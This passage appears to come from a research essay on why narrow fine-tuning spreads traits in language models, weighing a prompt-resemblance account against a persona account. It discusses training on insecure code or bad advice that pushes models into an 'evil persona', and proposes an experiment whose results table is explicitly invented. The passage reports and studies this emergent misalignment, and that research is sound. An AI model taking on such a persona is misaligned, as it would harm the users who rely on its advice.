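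The two explanations also overlap, because Li and colleagues measure distance between activations, which represent a prompt's subject and format but also who is speaking and what sort of reply is likely. Two prompts can be close because both concern money, or because both call for the same character. *Story Imprinting* shows that character can matter more than format, since habits from third-person stories carried over into chat, mainly in the assistant that resembled the character who had them. Zhao and colleagues' Persona Hierarchy Model combines the two ideas by using activation distance to measure how far a prompt's persona is from the default.

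Only the extreme claims conflict. The Hitler and spreadsheet results rule out the idea that the model only repeats trained phrases when prompts resemble those in its training data. The effects of format, the directions that don't transfer and the five identities rule out a complete switch to one stable character. Between these extremes, fine-tuning may strengthen several related tendencies that the model learned in pretraining, with each expressed more strongly in some contexts than in others.

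### How much this says about benign personas

Evil may be an unusually easy persona for a model to acquire. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that models have a few stable regions of behaviour that they tend to enter and stay in, and they find partial evidence for only three: the helpful assistant, the evil persona, and one that claims to be conscious. They treat most other characters, such as Charles Darwin, as roles that a model can play without taking on a stable profile. If they are right, training on bad advice may move a model into a region that already exists, while training on poetry or sarcasm may only teach the assistant a new style, because there is no matching region for it to enter.

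The resemblance account would predict the losses in the email test for such a manner, because the emails differed greatly from the chat data in both format and setting. The persona account does not easily explain why supervised and reinforcement learning produce different side effects when they target the same trait.

Some benign results do suggest that fine-tuning changes more than a model's manner. The liking for spreadsheets spread to logic puzzles, and *Story Imprinting* also reports a shift in moral priorities. When the characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first, GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 55% of its open-ended answers, compared with 21% when those characters argued for people alive today. Both models are far larger than the ones used in most open character training, so it is unclear whether an 8-billion-parameter model would make the same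 inferences.

Limited evidence suggests that wording alone can change smaller models' trait scores. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on 11 mixtures of text, such as legal or biomedical writing, and gave each version a Big Five questionnaire. They link a high proportion of commands in the text to higher extraversion, and call the link causal. But the mixtures differed in subject as well as phrasing, and a questionnaire score is a weak predictor of behavior.

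### An experiment that would separate them

Li and colleagues have released their fine-tuned models, so a first step needs no new training. Researchers could split each prompt's activation into the part that lies along known persona vectors and the remainder, then use each part separately to compute the prompt's distance from the training data. Resemblance works largely through character if the persona part better predicts the evil answers, and mostly through subject and format if the remainder does.

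A stronger test would change the training data. When Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code that the user had requested, the request could have prevented misalignment in two ways. It explains the flaws without malice, so the result seems to favour the persona account, but it also makes the training prompts less like the test questions, which contain no such request.

An experiment with the cautious adviser could separate the two explanations. A developer would train three models on the same money questions with the same cautious answers. The first model's questions would have nothing added, the second's would each include an irrelevant sentence, perhaps about the weather, and the third's would each include a sentence that gives another reason for the caution, such as a company rule that only the safest option may be recommended. The developer would vary the wording of both kinds of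 sentence and choose them so that they shift the original model's activations equally far. All three models should be equally cautious on money questions in their own training format. The developer would then test each model on tasks far from finance, such as clearing out old files, with no added sentence, and count how often it makes a backup first.

The table gives invented results for a case in which the original model makes a backup 20% of the time.

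| Sentence added in training | If character drives the spread | If distance drives the spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Irrelevant | 58% | 35% |
| Explains the caution away | 25% | 35% |

The irrelevant sentence is the control that the insecure-code experiment lacked. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* gives some reason to expect it to matter. The paper found that irrelevant prompts can suppress harmless traits in some set-ups, though it did not match the prompts for distance. If the irrelevant sentence lowered the rate from 60% to 45% and the company rule lowered it to 30%, distance would account for 15 of the 30 lost points, and what the answers imply about the adviser would account for the other 15.
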